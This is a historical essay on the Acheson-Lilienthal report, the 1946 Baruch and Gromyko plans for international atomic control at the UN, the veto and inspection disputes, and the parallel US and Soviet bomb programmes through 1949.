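International ownership of everything atomic would have been simpler to police, but the board thought it would concentrate too much power in one body, so it tried to separate dangerous activities from the rest. It considered an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material in sufficient quantity and quality, or turning that into a weapon.

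| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Uranium is the indispensable raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | It can produce bomb material directly |
| Running plutonium-producing reactors and extracting the plutonium | Dangerous | They too can produce bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It leads to the weapon itself |
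| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | They are no use for a bomb |
| Running small research reactors | Safe | They produce too little fissile material |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Safe under supervision | Diverted fuel would take two or three years to yield a few bombs |

Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but it is on the list because a reactor that starts with enough uranium can convert it into bomb material.

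Power reactors were harder to classify as safe or dangerous. The board imagined stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts that would burn fuel without making more of it. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody secretly added uranium or thorium, from which the reactors could breed fissile material. The fuel had to come from the dangerous plants, which would generate power as a by-product. The board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous one, so about half of all atomic power would be an international monopoly. It expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge advanced.

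### The Atomic Development Authority

Under the plan, a United Nations Atomic Development Authority would have carried out all nuclear work classed as dangerous. It would have owned or leased the world's workable uranium and thorium deposits, surveyed for new ones, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It would eventually have taken over Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would have leased fuel to national power stations and research reactors rather than sell it, so its staff would have had the right to enter under the lease. The same engineers would have advised on the reactors and inspected them.

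The board thought this mixture of jobs would solve the recruiting problem. A force that only searched for wrongdoing would draw the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, whereas a body that was developing a new industry could attract the sort who went into the airlines. Development work would also keep the inspectors' knowledge up to date. The board gave the Authority, though a peace organisation, the job of researching atomic explosives, because a control body that did not understand new kinds of bomb could not recognise someone preparing to make one.

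Leases and surveys would not have given inspectors access to every building. The board suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. The board admitted that this procedure needed much more work. A government determined to cheat would also have resisted at this point, since the request for access would come only after the suspicion had become public.

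Zaidi and Dafoe note that the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have bound states more tightly and reached further into their territory than even the United Nations Charter did. They attribute the serious consideration it received to fear of the bomb, the experience of the war, enthusiasm for new international institutions and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it.

### The strategic balance

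The Authority could not defend its plants against the country in which they stood. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, said that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The plan relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stocks among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would immediately and unmistakably alert the other countries, and the seizing state would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war.

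The existing arrangement gave other countries much less. The big plants were all in the United States, so a government that feared the Americans could either trust their peaceful intentions or start a secret programme. The board said this openly, which was unusual for an American document of 1946. But under its plan, a country that had never built a plutonium works would have one within reach of its army.

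A simple calculation illustrates what the balance was supposed to achieve. Suppose that a plant makes about 250 grams of plutonium a day, or nearly eight kilograms a month, which is roughly enough for one bomb, and that a state which takes over such a plant needs nine months to produce its first bomb and then makes one a month. State A takes over a plant in month 0, and State B responds by doing the same as soon as it can.

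| Situation | Delay before B starts | B's first bomb | A's bombs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seizes a plant openly; B has a similar one and takes a month to decide | 1 month | Month 10 | 2 |
| A diverts plutonium secretly for eight months; B has a similar plant and then takes a month to decide | 9 months | Month 18 | 10 |
| A seizes a plant openly; B takes a month to decide and two years to build its own | 25 months | Month 34 | 26 |

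Once both countries are producing bombs, A's lead equals its monthly output multiplied by the number of months B was delayed in starting. The plan would have shortened that delay in two ways. Making the activity itself illegal would have removed most of the time A could conceal its work, and placing plants in several countries would have removed the time B needed to build its own.

A one-month delay is more dangerous when countries host stored plutonium. If each hosts 40 kilograms, enough for five bombs, and needs three months to turn the metal into weapons, A has five bombs in month 3 and B, starting a month later, has five in month 4. In the month between, A could use its bombs on B's plants while B has none. This is why the board wanted the Authority to keep stocks as small as economic operation allowed.

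How much that month matters depends on how decisive the first few bombs are. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) criticises American officials of the time for assuming that the aggressor would always win, since a victim who can strike back may deter the attack. The criticism is fair for two armed states, but it applies less here because B has nothing ready to strike back with. B's better hope would be that other countries also hosted plants and that five bombs could not destroy them all.

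### The trouble with denaturing

Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element that made it unsuitable for bombs but left it usable as fuel. The denaturant for uranium-235 is uranium-238, and for plutonium it is chiefly plutonium-240. Ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes. The board wrote that denatured material would not work in any effective bomb then known unless somebody first removed the denaturant, which would take a large plant and considerable skill. It warned that advances in bomb design might change this.

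Newspaper readers thought denaturing came closer to solving the problem than it did. Within two weeks of the report's publication, Groves convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct this impression. Their statement, in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), said that a control system based only on denaturing would not be safe. In some cases denatured material would still explode, though much less effectively. Building a separation plant and purifying enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a plant already existed, the work would take only some months, so nobody should count on even a year without good assurance that there was no hidden plant.

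Denaturing was an effective but reversible safeguard for uranium, and a weaker one for plutonium. According to Nuclear Policy 101, scientists already had ideas for bomb designs that would make plutonium-240 less of an obstacle, including hollow cores and cores suspended inside a gap. They had thought these too risky for the first bombs, but American tests in the late 1940s showed that they worked. A country with a better design could therefore use denatured plutonium without a separation plant.

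The mistake undermined the part of the plan that left some atomic power to national governments, though the Authority would still have owned the mines and the main plants. If the fuel in national power stations could be used in bombs, the Authority would have had to guard those stations far more closely or own them too. The plan already asked states to give up a great deal, and it would then have offered them less in return.

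### Objections of 1946 and the replies

Some critics thought the science was moving too fast for any scheme to last. One high official had reportedly predicted that people would soon extract atomic energy from common materials such as clay. The board replied that uranium was the only natural material that could start a chain reaction, that this rested on firm physics, and that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions. Nuclear Policy 101 says that people then believed uranium to be extremely scarce. The board was more careful, and expected prospectors to find many new sources. It also told the Authority to study recovery from low-grade material, but it still underestimated how far the search might have to spread. The board thought that nobody would be able to sustain fusion on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but that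 weapon needed an atomic bomb to ignite it, so control of uranium would have covered it too.

Others wanted to abandon atomic energy and outlaw research on it. The board answered that no police force could suppress curiosity and that peaceful work would make a control agency worth joining. The second argument relied on untested hopes for cheap power and medical uses.

The most common American worry was that the plan would give away secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures, those needed to discuss the plan, might take up to a year off a five-year foreign bomb programme. The consultants doubted that anyone could give a reliable figure. They noted that a committee including the wartime laboratory heads had already recommended eventually releasing all of this information for the good of American science and security. They also argued that the monopoly would end within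 five to twenty years anyway, and that the plan would only bring that date forward.

The board answered readers who found the whole idea too radical with the question it had asked itself, "What are the alternatives?" This is a strong reply to someone who thinks an atomic arms race intolerable, but it does nothing to persuade a government that would rather have its own bombs.

### Enforcement, timing and American bombs

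The plan would have warned other nations of a violation in time for them to act, alone or together, but the board left it to them to decide how. The Department of Energy says the plan deliberately omitted penalties because they would have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who took the American proposal to the United Nations, later added penalties that no veto could block.

The board also left most of the timetable to negotiation, fixing only the few points the system could not work without. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials first, and it had to receive the technical information for each job before starting it. The United States could transfer Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos and its existing stocks in many different orders. The board wrote that the order might decide whether other nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether the system worked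 once it was running.

The plan was technically correct, but it set aside the part of the problem that Moscow would care about most. Control of raw materials would have meant geologists travelling through the Soviet Union while the United States still had its plants and bombs. The board reassured Americans that they would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any time during the transition. A Soviet official could infer from the same passage that the Soviet Union would be at a disadvantage.

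The plan set no date for an end to American bomb-making. Acheson and his committee said in their covering letter that manufacture would have to stop at "some stage", which the American government would choose in the light of its own security. It need not stop when the United States made the proposal or when the Authority opened. Bush and Groves, who both signed the letter, had suggested four months earlier storing the bomb material as bars during the talks.

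## The Baruch and Gromyko plans at the United Nations, 1946–1949

On 18 March 1946, the day after Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes, Truman named Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UNAEC. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had made a fortune on Wall Street and advised presidents of both parties. Truman chose him more for his standing with Congress and the public than for any knowledge of atomic energy. Legislators were still fighting over how to control atomic energy at home, and news of Soviet spying in Canada had made them more anxious to keep the "secret" of the bomb. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had given written assurances that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress. Before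 the talks opened, Baruch had therefore committed himself to requiring safeguards first.

Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which he feared would make him a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He asked the group that wrote it to stay on as advisers, but they declined, partly to remain free to disagree with him in public. He brought in his own team, mostly bankers, along with a mining engineer, Fred Searls. One of the bankers, John Hancock, complained that scientists were unbending in their own field and carried the habit into politics. The two groups met several times that spring but agreed on little.

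### What Baruch changed

At a joint meeting, the consultants and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed adding penalties to the plan because they did not think penalties could work in the political conditions of 1946. Lilienthal granted that his plan only gave warning of a violation, but he argued that nobody could offer absolute security. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months and that the American people ought to know how little that was. He had first wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, but Byrnes told him that would be a serious mistake. Wu suggests that Baruch insisted on penalties partly because he had lost that argument.

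Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties against a violator, including itself. Baruch wanted to suspend this right only for violations of the atomic treaty. He consulted the military chiefs. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Carl Spaatz of the air forces favoured them. Wu found that the chiefs' opinions did not influence the decision. Truman approved both the penalties and the end of the veto over them.

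Baruch also gave the Authority a smaller role in mining. The consultants had proposed that it manage the world's uranium mines, but Searls thought it could not, and mining executives told Baruch the same. Hancock, who preferred more inspection, added that no country would hand over mines where uranium was a by-product of other important mining. Acheson replied that the Soviets would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men did not resolve the disagreement. Baruch chose the word "dominion", which could mean different things for different deposits. An American memorandum in July explained that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium mined, while national companies could continue to do the mining.

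This concession undid the consultants' "red light" rule, which made any national mine a violation. Inspectors would again have to track the ore to make sure no one diverted it.

The plan also called for an early survey of uranium and thorium everywhere, including the Soviet Union. Baruch had inherited this idea from the consultants, who had made raw materials the first step, but Zaidi and Dafoe treat it as one of the plan's central elements. They point out that the Soviets would have had to reveal secret information before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Because the United States would have lost little in the opening stages, it could have abandoned the process partway, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

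### The two plans of June 1946

Baruch presented his plan to the UNAEC's opening session in New York on 14 June. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and that the United States was ready to give up the bomb if the world would join in a pact. He was explicit that the manufacture of bombs would stop, and the United States would dispose of those it had, only after the parties had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments.

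Baruch listed five offences that should carry penalties, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and suggested that individuals could answer for them on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate in the Security Council. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its soil might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He never said what the punishment for a state would be, though in private he recognised that it might be war.

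Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June. He proposed a convention under which states would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. Each state would also pass laws to punish violators on its own territory. He proposed two committees, one to arrange exchanges of scientific information and one to study how to ensure compliance. The only part of Baruch's speech he addressed directly was the veto, which he said had to stay.

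| | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creates the Authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its dominion | States ban the making and use of atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months |
| Who bears the risk | The Soviet Union, which admits foreign geologists while the United States keeps its plants and bombs | The United States, which gives up its bombs before anyone has agreed how to check other countries |
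| Middle steps | The Authority takes over the dangerous plants, and the United States hands over information as each stage requires it | Two committees work out the exchange of information and the means of ensuring compliance |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly the Soviet Union, because the United States can still stop and keep its lead | The United States, because the committees may never agree |
| Last step | With control working, bomb-making stops and the United States disposes of its bombs | Whatever system of control the committees have devised begins work |
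| Who bears the risk | The United States, which has to trust the Authority to find any hidden programme | Every state that complies, if the control system is weak |
| Inspection | Free access for the Authority's staff in every country | Left to a committee |
| Enforcement | Penalties through the Security Council, with no veto | National laws, with possible sanctions for a committee to study and the veto intact |

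Each government proposed a sequence of steps that required the other to be the first to risk the worst result in the stag hunt, which was to hold back while its rival armed. In a letter to Baruch that July, Truman wrote that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that other countries could not arm.

Every state would have made the same promise under Gromyko's plan, which made it look even-handed, but only the United States had bombs to destroy. The three-month deadline would also have passed before inspectors could check on anyone. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought that Gromyko had offered no plan, only a few principles and some deliberately vague language about control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviet government ever expected the United States to accept. On this view, it wanted a propaganda success and perhaps a closer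 look at the American programme.

Baruch had called his own plan a basis for discussion, but he soon treated it as close to final.

### Bikini and the first summer of talks

On 1 and 25 July 1946, while the UNAEC's committees were meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. An aircraft dropped the first over a fleet of old warships, and the Navy set off the second under water. The military wanted to learn what atomic bombs did to ships, and it had planned the tests before Baruch took up his post. The tests changed nothing in either plan, but they showed the American government working out how to use the bomb while it was asking other countries to believe that it would give the bomb up.

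Congress added to this impression in late July, when it passed the Atomic Energy Act. The act put the American programme under a civilian commission and gave any future control treaty precedence over its own provisions. But it forbade any exchange of information with other countries on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards were in place. A foreign reader could take the law as proof either that Americans were preparing for international control or that they meant to keep their monopoly.

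In July, Gromyko told the UNAEC that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty, that its importance had been greatly exaggerated, and that the only real method of control was cooperation among the United Nations. The delegates then put the political argument aside and asked a committee of scientists whether control was technically possible.

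The scientists reported on 2 October that they had found no technical reason to think control impossible. They had deliberately left politics out. Nearly all their information came from American publications, so the Soviet member called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". His complaint was fair, since the Americans had published only what they thought safe, but he offered no facts that would have changed the conclusions.

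### The dispute over the veto

Gromyko told the UNAEC in July that it would be wrong, and perhaps fatal, to undermine the unanimity of the great powers. Baruch also refused to compromise. He repeated that he wanted an exception to the veto for atomic energy only, and that states would accept it freely by signing the treaty. His suspicion of the veto was understandable, because the Soviet Union had used it often in the Security Council's first months. Many Americans assumed that any violator would be the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

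But the veto mattered much less to enforcement than Baruch thought. If the Soviet Union built a bomb in breach of the treaty, the only punishment likely to stop it was war. Governments willing to go to war would have done so despite a Soviet veto, and a majority vote would not have persuaded the others to fight. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore consider the veto "probably strategically worthless" once an agreement had broken down. Acheson had opposed the penalties from the start, and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch had chosen the wrong issue on which to make a stand.

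The American delegation itself described a way round the veto. In its memorandum of 12 July, it cited Article 51 of the Charter, which lets states defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack. It suggested that the atomic treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. If the Soviet Union had agreed to that definition, other countries could have acted against a violation without asking the Security Council.

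The veto could have mattered in a narrower case. If a small country under Soviet protection had broken the treaty, a council vote would have given other governments legal justification for sanctions short of war, and a Soviet veto would have blocked it. Removing the veto therefore offered a real advantage, but a modest one compared with the trouble the demand caused.

The United States had also wanted the veto. When the powers drafted the UN Charter in 1945, American experts looked for a way to let the Security Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let other countries send American troops into action and did not believe Congress would either. Baruch was now asking Moscow to accept the same loss of control. The United States would have given up its veto too, but unlike the Soviet Union, it could count on a majority in the United Nations.

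Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, concluded that Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", since they could defend the Charter and the equality of the great powers without having to keep explaining why they would not admit inspectors.

### Wallace's letter

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and Roosevelt's former vice-president, was the cabinet's leading advocate of an understanding with Moscow. On 23 July 1946 he sent Truman a long private letter about American policy. He asked how Americans would see it if the Soviet Union alone had the atomic bomb, and also had long-range bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. He listed the Bikini tests among the things that made American talk of peace sound hollow.

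Wallace's main objection to the Baruch plan was to the order of its steps. In his view, the Soviet Union had only two advantages in bargaining, because the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The plan required Moscow to reveal both at once, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. Wallace wanted a treaty that set out the whole sequence in advance, including what the United States would do and when. He thought the veto question "irrelevant", according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a New Zealand newspaper's report of the letter. He admitted that the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up, but thought the United States should seek agreement anyway, because it would never again have so much to bargain with.

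The Department of Commerce published the letter in September, when it seemed about to leak. Baruch was furious and said that Wallace had his facts wrong. He was right that Wallace had overstated the discretion that the plan gave Washington. Baruch's speech had said that the treaty itself would fix the stages, or at least the means of moving from one to the next, so Washington would not have been formally free to decide at each stage whether to continue. But Wallace was right about who had to show what first. Neither the speech nor the memoranda that followed gave a date for the end of bomb-making, or a test for deciding when it should end, so the Soviets would have had to agree to the survey before they knew how long the American monopoly would last.

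Baruch and Wallace met but settled nothing. *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946) reports that Baruch told a press conference on 2 October that Wallace's account was either misinformation or complete distortion. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the deadlock. By then Wallace was out of office, because Truman had demanded his resignation on 20 September. Byrnes, who was negotiating in Paris, had insisted that Truman choose between Wallace's line and Byrnes's firm one. That dispute was about policy towards the Soviet Union in general, and the administration never seriously examined Wallace's complaint about the stages.

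Baruch defended the American position in a speech that October, asking why America alone should have to make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament". This was a reasonable answer to Gromyko's demand that the bombs be destroyed first, but it did not address Wallace's request for a timetable that would bind both sides.

### How inspection entered the Soviet position

Molotov came to New York that autumn for the General Assembly, which was discussing a general reduction of armaments. On 29 October he attacked the Baruch plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else." He then presented a four-point disarmament proposal that made a ban on atomic weapons the most urgent task but did not mention inspection.

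Some Soviet officials already saw this as a weakness. On 12 October, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation at the UNAEC, had written to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, the security chief in charge of the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification in principle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's personal papers, suggests it was no coincidence that Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary.

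On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for saying nothing about international control. He suggested adding a fifth point that called for permanent control within the framework of the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate from inspection of atomic energy. He reasoned that arms reductions would need inspectors temporarily, while atomic energy would need them permanently. Late in the month he approved a small change to the wording.

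The cables show a real change in the Soviet position, since Gromyko had dismissed inspection in July. The reason Molotov gave Stalin was that the Americans were scoring points, not that inspection would make the Soviet Union safer or an agreement more likely. The proposal tied the inspectors to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and did not specify what they could visit.

Stalin was still attending to wording in December. When the Americans submitted a draft resolution on arms reduction, Molotov recommended accepting it with changes. Stalin told him which phrases to insist on and advised against adding anything that was bound to fail. A committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted the resulting text on 14 December. It was easy to agree on because it called for a ban on atomic weapons without settling when the ban would take effect or who would check compliance.

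The Wilson Center concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and for that he needed a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan. Gromyko, who took part in the talks, was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but he said so four decades later, and the cables contain no such statement.

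### The vote of December 1946

Baruch wanted the UNAEC to endorse his principles before the end of the year. On 5 December he submitted them for its first report, and the commission included them. The report went further than his speech in some respects, requiring that inspectors have unimpeded access to every country's territory even if local authorities objected. It followed Baruch in not requiring international ownership of mines.

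Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the report at the end of December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet delegation abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The vote took place in the commission, where no veto applied, although some later accounts, including that of Zaidi and Dafoe, place it in the Security Council. On 31 December the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

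Truman congratulated Baruch on a vote of "ten to nothing, with two states abstaining" and called it a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. The vote showed that most of the other members would follow the American lead, but it did not bring agreement any closer with the Soviet Union, the country the Americans most wanted to keep from building a bomb. Baruch resigned on 4 January 1947, saying that the regular American delegate, Warren Austin, should represent the country in the Security Council.

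### Stalemate, 1947–1949

The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the Baruch plan as a dead letter by early 1947 and the debate that followed as token. Some Americans who had worked on the plan wanted to withdraw from the talks, but allied governments persuaded them not to. In March the Security Council returned the UNAEC's report and asked for another.

The delegates' second report, in September 1947, tried to both define and limit the Authority's powers. The Authority would own uranium and the dangerous plants as a trustee for all the member states. The treaty itself would fix the distribution of plants and stocks among countries, so that the Authority's staff could not shift the military balance. Some of the report's 21 proposals on inspection would have required inspectors to get a warrant before searching for hidden plants. These proposals addressed some reasonable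 fears about foreign officials with unlimited powers, but they still assumed that countries would admit foreign officials.

The Soviet Union offered twelve amendments to the first report and, for the first time, some detail on inspection. It would accept periodic visits to declared plants, but not inspectors stationed in the country, and it said almost nothing about how to find undeclared plants. The majority thought this useless. Their objection about undeclared plants was hard to dispute, because a state that wanted a secret bomb would be unlikely to build it in a declared plant.

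The Soviets went a little further on voting, proposing an amendment that would have let the control body adopt decisions by majority "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which cases these were, because the discussion might have moved from the Security Council's veto to the less sensitive question of how inspectors would work. Wu, following him, blames Baruch for insisting on his original terms. But both date the amendment to 1947, after Baruch had left, so his successors must share the blame for not asking.

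At one point, the dispute over the order of steps became a dispute over the meaning of "destruction". The Soviets proposed an amendment requiring the destruction of all atomic weapons, finished and unfinished. The American delegate replied that the real danger was the fissile material inside the bomb, not the mechanism, because a government could put the material into a new bomb. The Soviets agreed that the material should go to peaceful uses, but they refused to discuss who would control it separately from the destruction of the weapons. The delegates tried to write a resolution but could not agree on a definition of "destruction". On timing, the United States still said it would give up its bombs at whatever stage it became clear to the world that the safeguards protected everyone.

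Ten members voted for the second report. This time the Soviet Union voted against it, and only Poland abstained. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, did not take up the report. In April 1948 the majority formally rejected the Soviet proposals, saying that they ignored existing technical knowledge. On 17 May it adopted a third report, admitting that the talks had reached an impasse and asking for them to be suspended.

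That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly, whose resolutions were not binding, endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and insisted that the UNAEC carry on. In a draft directive of November 1948, Soviet officials told their delegates to answer a proposal for national quotas of atomic production by saying that quotas were of no use without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

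By 1949 neither side had anything new to offer. In November the General Assembly agreed to suspend the UNAEC's work, two months after Truman had announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

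## The American and Soviet bomb programmes during the talks, 1945–1949

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the atomic bomb the Soviet state's first priority. Baruch presented his plan to the UNAEC almost ten months later, so the Soviet crash programme was under way before either government had made an offer.

### Stalin's order and the Special Committee

Until then the Soviet effort had been small. In September 1942 the Soviet leadership asked the Academy of Sciences to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, 1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The historian David Holloway estimated that the effort employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945 (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

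The August order (translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945) put Beria at the head of a nine-member Special Committee that included two physicists. Its tasks were to direct the research, find uranium at home and abroad, create an atomic industry and produce a bomb. A new agency, the First Main Directorate, would run the laboratories and plants, and no other Soviet body could interfere with it or ask about its work. Beria also took charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic research. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two physicists, complained to Stalin that autumn that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa later left the committee, which Beria continued to head.

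The United Nations General Assembly created the UNAEC on 24 January 1946. The next evening Stalin received Kurchatov in the Kremlin and told him to stop thinking small and work "on a Russian scale". According to Kurchatov's notes, which the Cold War International History Project published, Stalin promised that several thousand people could live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. The Project's editors inferred from the timing that Stalin had little faith in the coming talks. They are probably right, though he could equally have wanted a bomb in case the talks failed, as the Americans did.

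On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed his ban on atomic weapons, Stalin's Council of Ministers ordered a new design bureau to build two types of atomic bomb. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, calls the bombs "jet engines", one using "heavy fuel" (plutonium) and the other "light fuel" (uranium-235). The bureau was to have the plutonium bomb ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948 and the uranium bomb by 1 June 1948. Annexes assigned the bureau up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve, raised salaries and guaranteed staff three meals a day, when much of the country was hungry.

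### The search for uranium

In August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where the uranium for a Soviet bomb would come from. Geologists knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, which could not produce much. The Americans had the rich ore of the Belgian Congo, and in 1944 they and the British had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's supply. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes Groves as the driving force behind it.

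Groves's secret letter of 3 December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, reported that the Trust's member nations controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. Later writers often misquote this as a share of the world's uranium. Groves also considered large low-grade deposits that a government might mine in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. He gave the Trust's nations 35 per cent of these and divided the other 65 per cent between Russia and Argentina. He thought Russian ore far inferior and almost certainly out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

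Stalin disregarded them. In May 1945 a Soviet mission to Germany, which included the physicist Yulii Khariton, had already found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. The Trust assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project, so this find nearly provided it. Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year on his first reactor. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, inside the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the early programme's uranium came from Eastern Europe. Holloway noted that, according to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project by 1951. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, including some 200,000 in Eastern Europe.

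The American attempt to monopolise uranium delayed the Soviet programme but also gave Stalin evidence of American intentions. Soviet intelligence knew that American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory due to come under Soviet occupation, and that Groves had arranged the bombing of a uranium plant north of Berlin. Baruch's plan opened with an international survey of uranium, which Soviet officials saw as a proposal from a government that had spent two years trying to keep uranium away from them.

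### Espionage, the Smyth Report and the first Soviet test

Under pressure to finish quickly, Kurchatov and Khariton copied the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs's description. Kurchatov could not tell his staff where this information came from. Many of them assumed that another Soviet team had been working on the same problems, and some learned the truth only as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

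The American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945 to set out what its own scientists could discuss in public. The report described the routes to fissile material that had worked but left out implosion. A Russian translation followed within months, and Kurchatov could give it to engineers who had no clearance to see stolen papers. When Beria sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr in Copenhagen in November 1945, Bohr's answers contained nothing beyond the Smyth Report, according to the Cold War International History Project.

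After 1945, producing fissile material held up the Soviet bomb much more than the physics did, which limited how much time the spies could save. Stolen information spared Kurchatov false starts, particularly on plutonium, of which he had no sample to measure. Holloway thought that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly. Any design still needed fissile material, but trouble with the first production reactor shut it down for a year, and the enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

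Kurchatov's experimental reactor started up in December 1946, the same month the UNAEC voted on Baruch's principles. Beria came to watch and asked how he could be sure it was working. He again had doubts at the 1949 bomb test, and asked a physicist who had been a Soviet observer at Bikini whether the explosion looked like the American one. Soviet scientists later joked that he had based the list of honours on the punishments he had planned in case of failure.

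The National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) dates the first Soviet bomb test, in Kazakhstan, to 29 August 1949. Some accounts give 23 September, the day Truman announced it. Americans were astonished at how quickly the Soviets had built a bomb, although the test came twenty months later than the Soviet schedule of 1946 had planned.

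### The American stockpile

The American programme nearly stopped after the war. In July 1945 army planners expected to deliver about three bombs in September and perhaps seven in December. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) shows that production fell far short of these forecasts for more than two years.

| Year | Bombs built | Bombs in the stockpile | Total explosive power (megatons) |
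|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 4.19 |

The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has higher numbers than the Department of Energy's, rising from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. The department's figures are better because it worked from the government's own records. Both tables show the same slow start, followed by a jump in 1948.

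Even these small totals overstate how many bombs the country could have used. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bombs from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, took the commission's first report to the White House on 3 April 1947. The number of bombs was left blank for secrecy, and Lilienthal told Truman the figure aloud. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes Truman as visibly shocked. According to the report, none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that knew how to assemble them had broken up, and the military teams that would replace them had not finished training.

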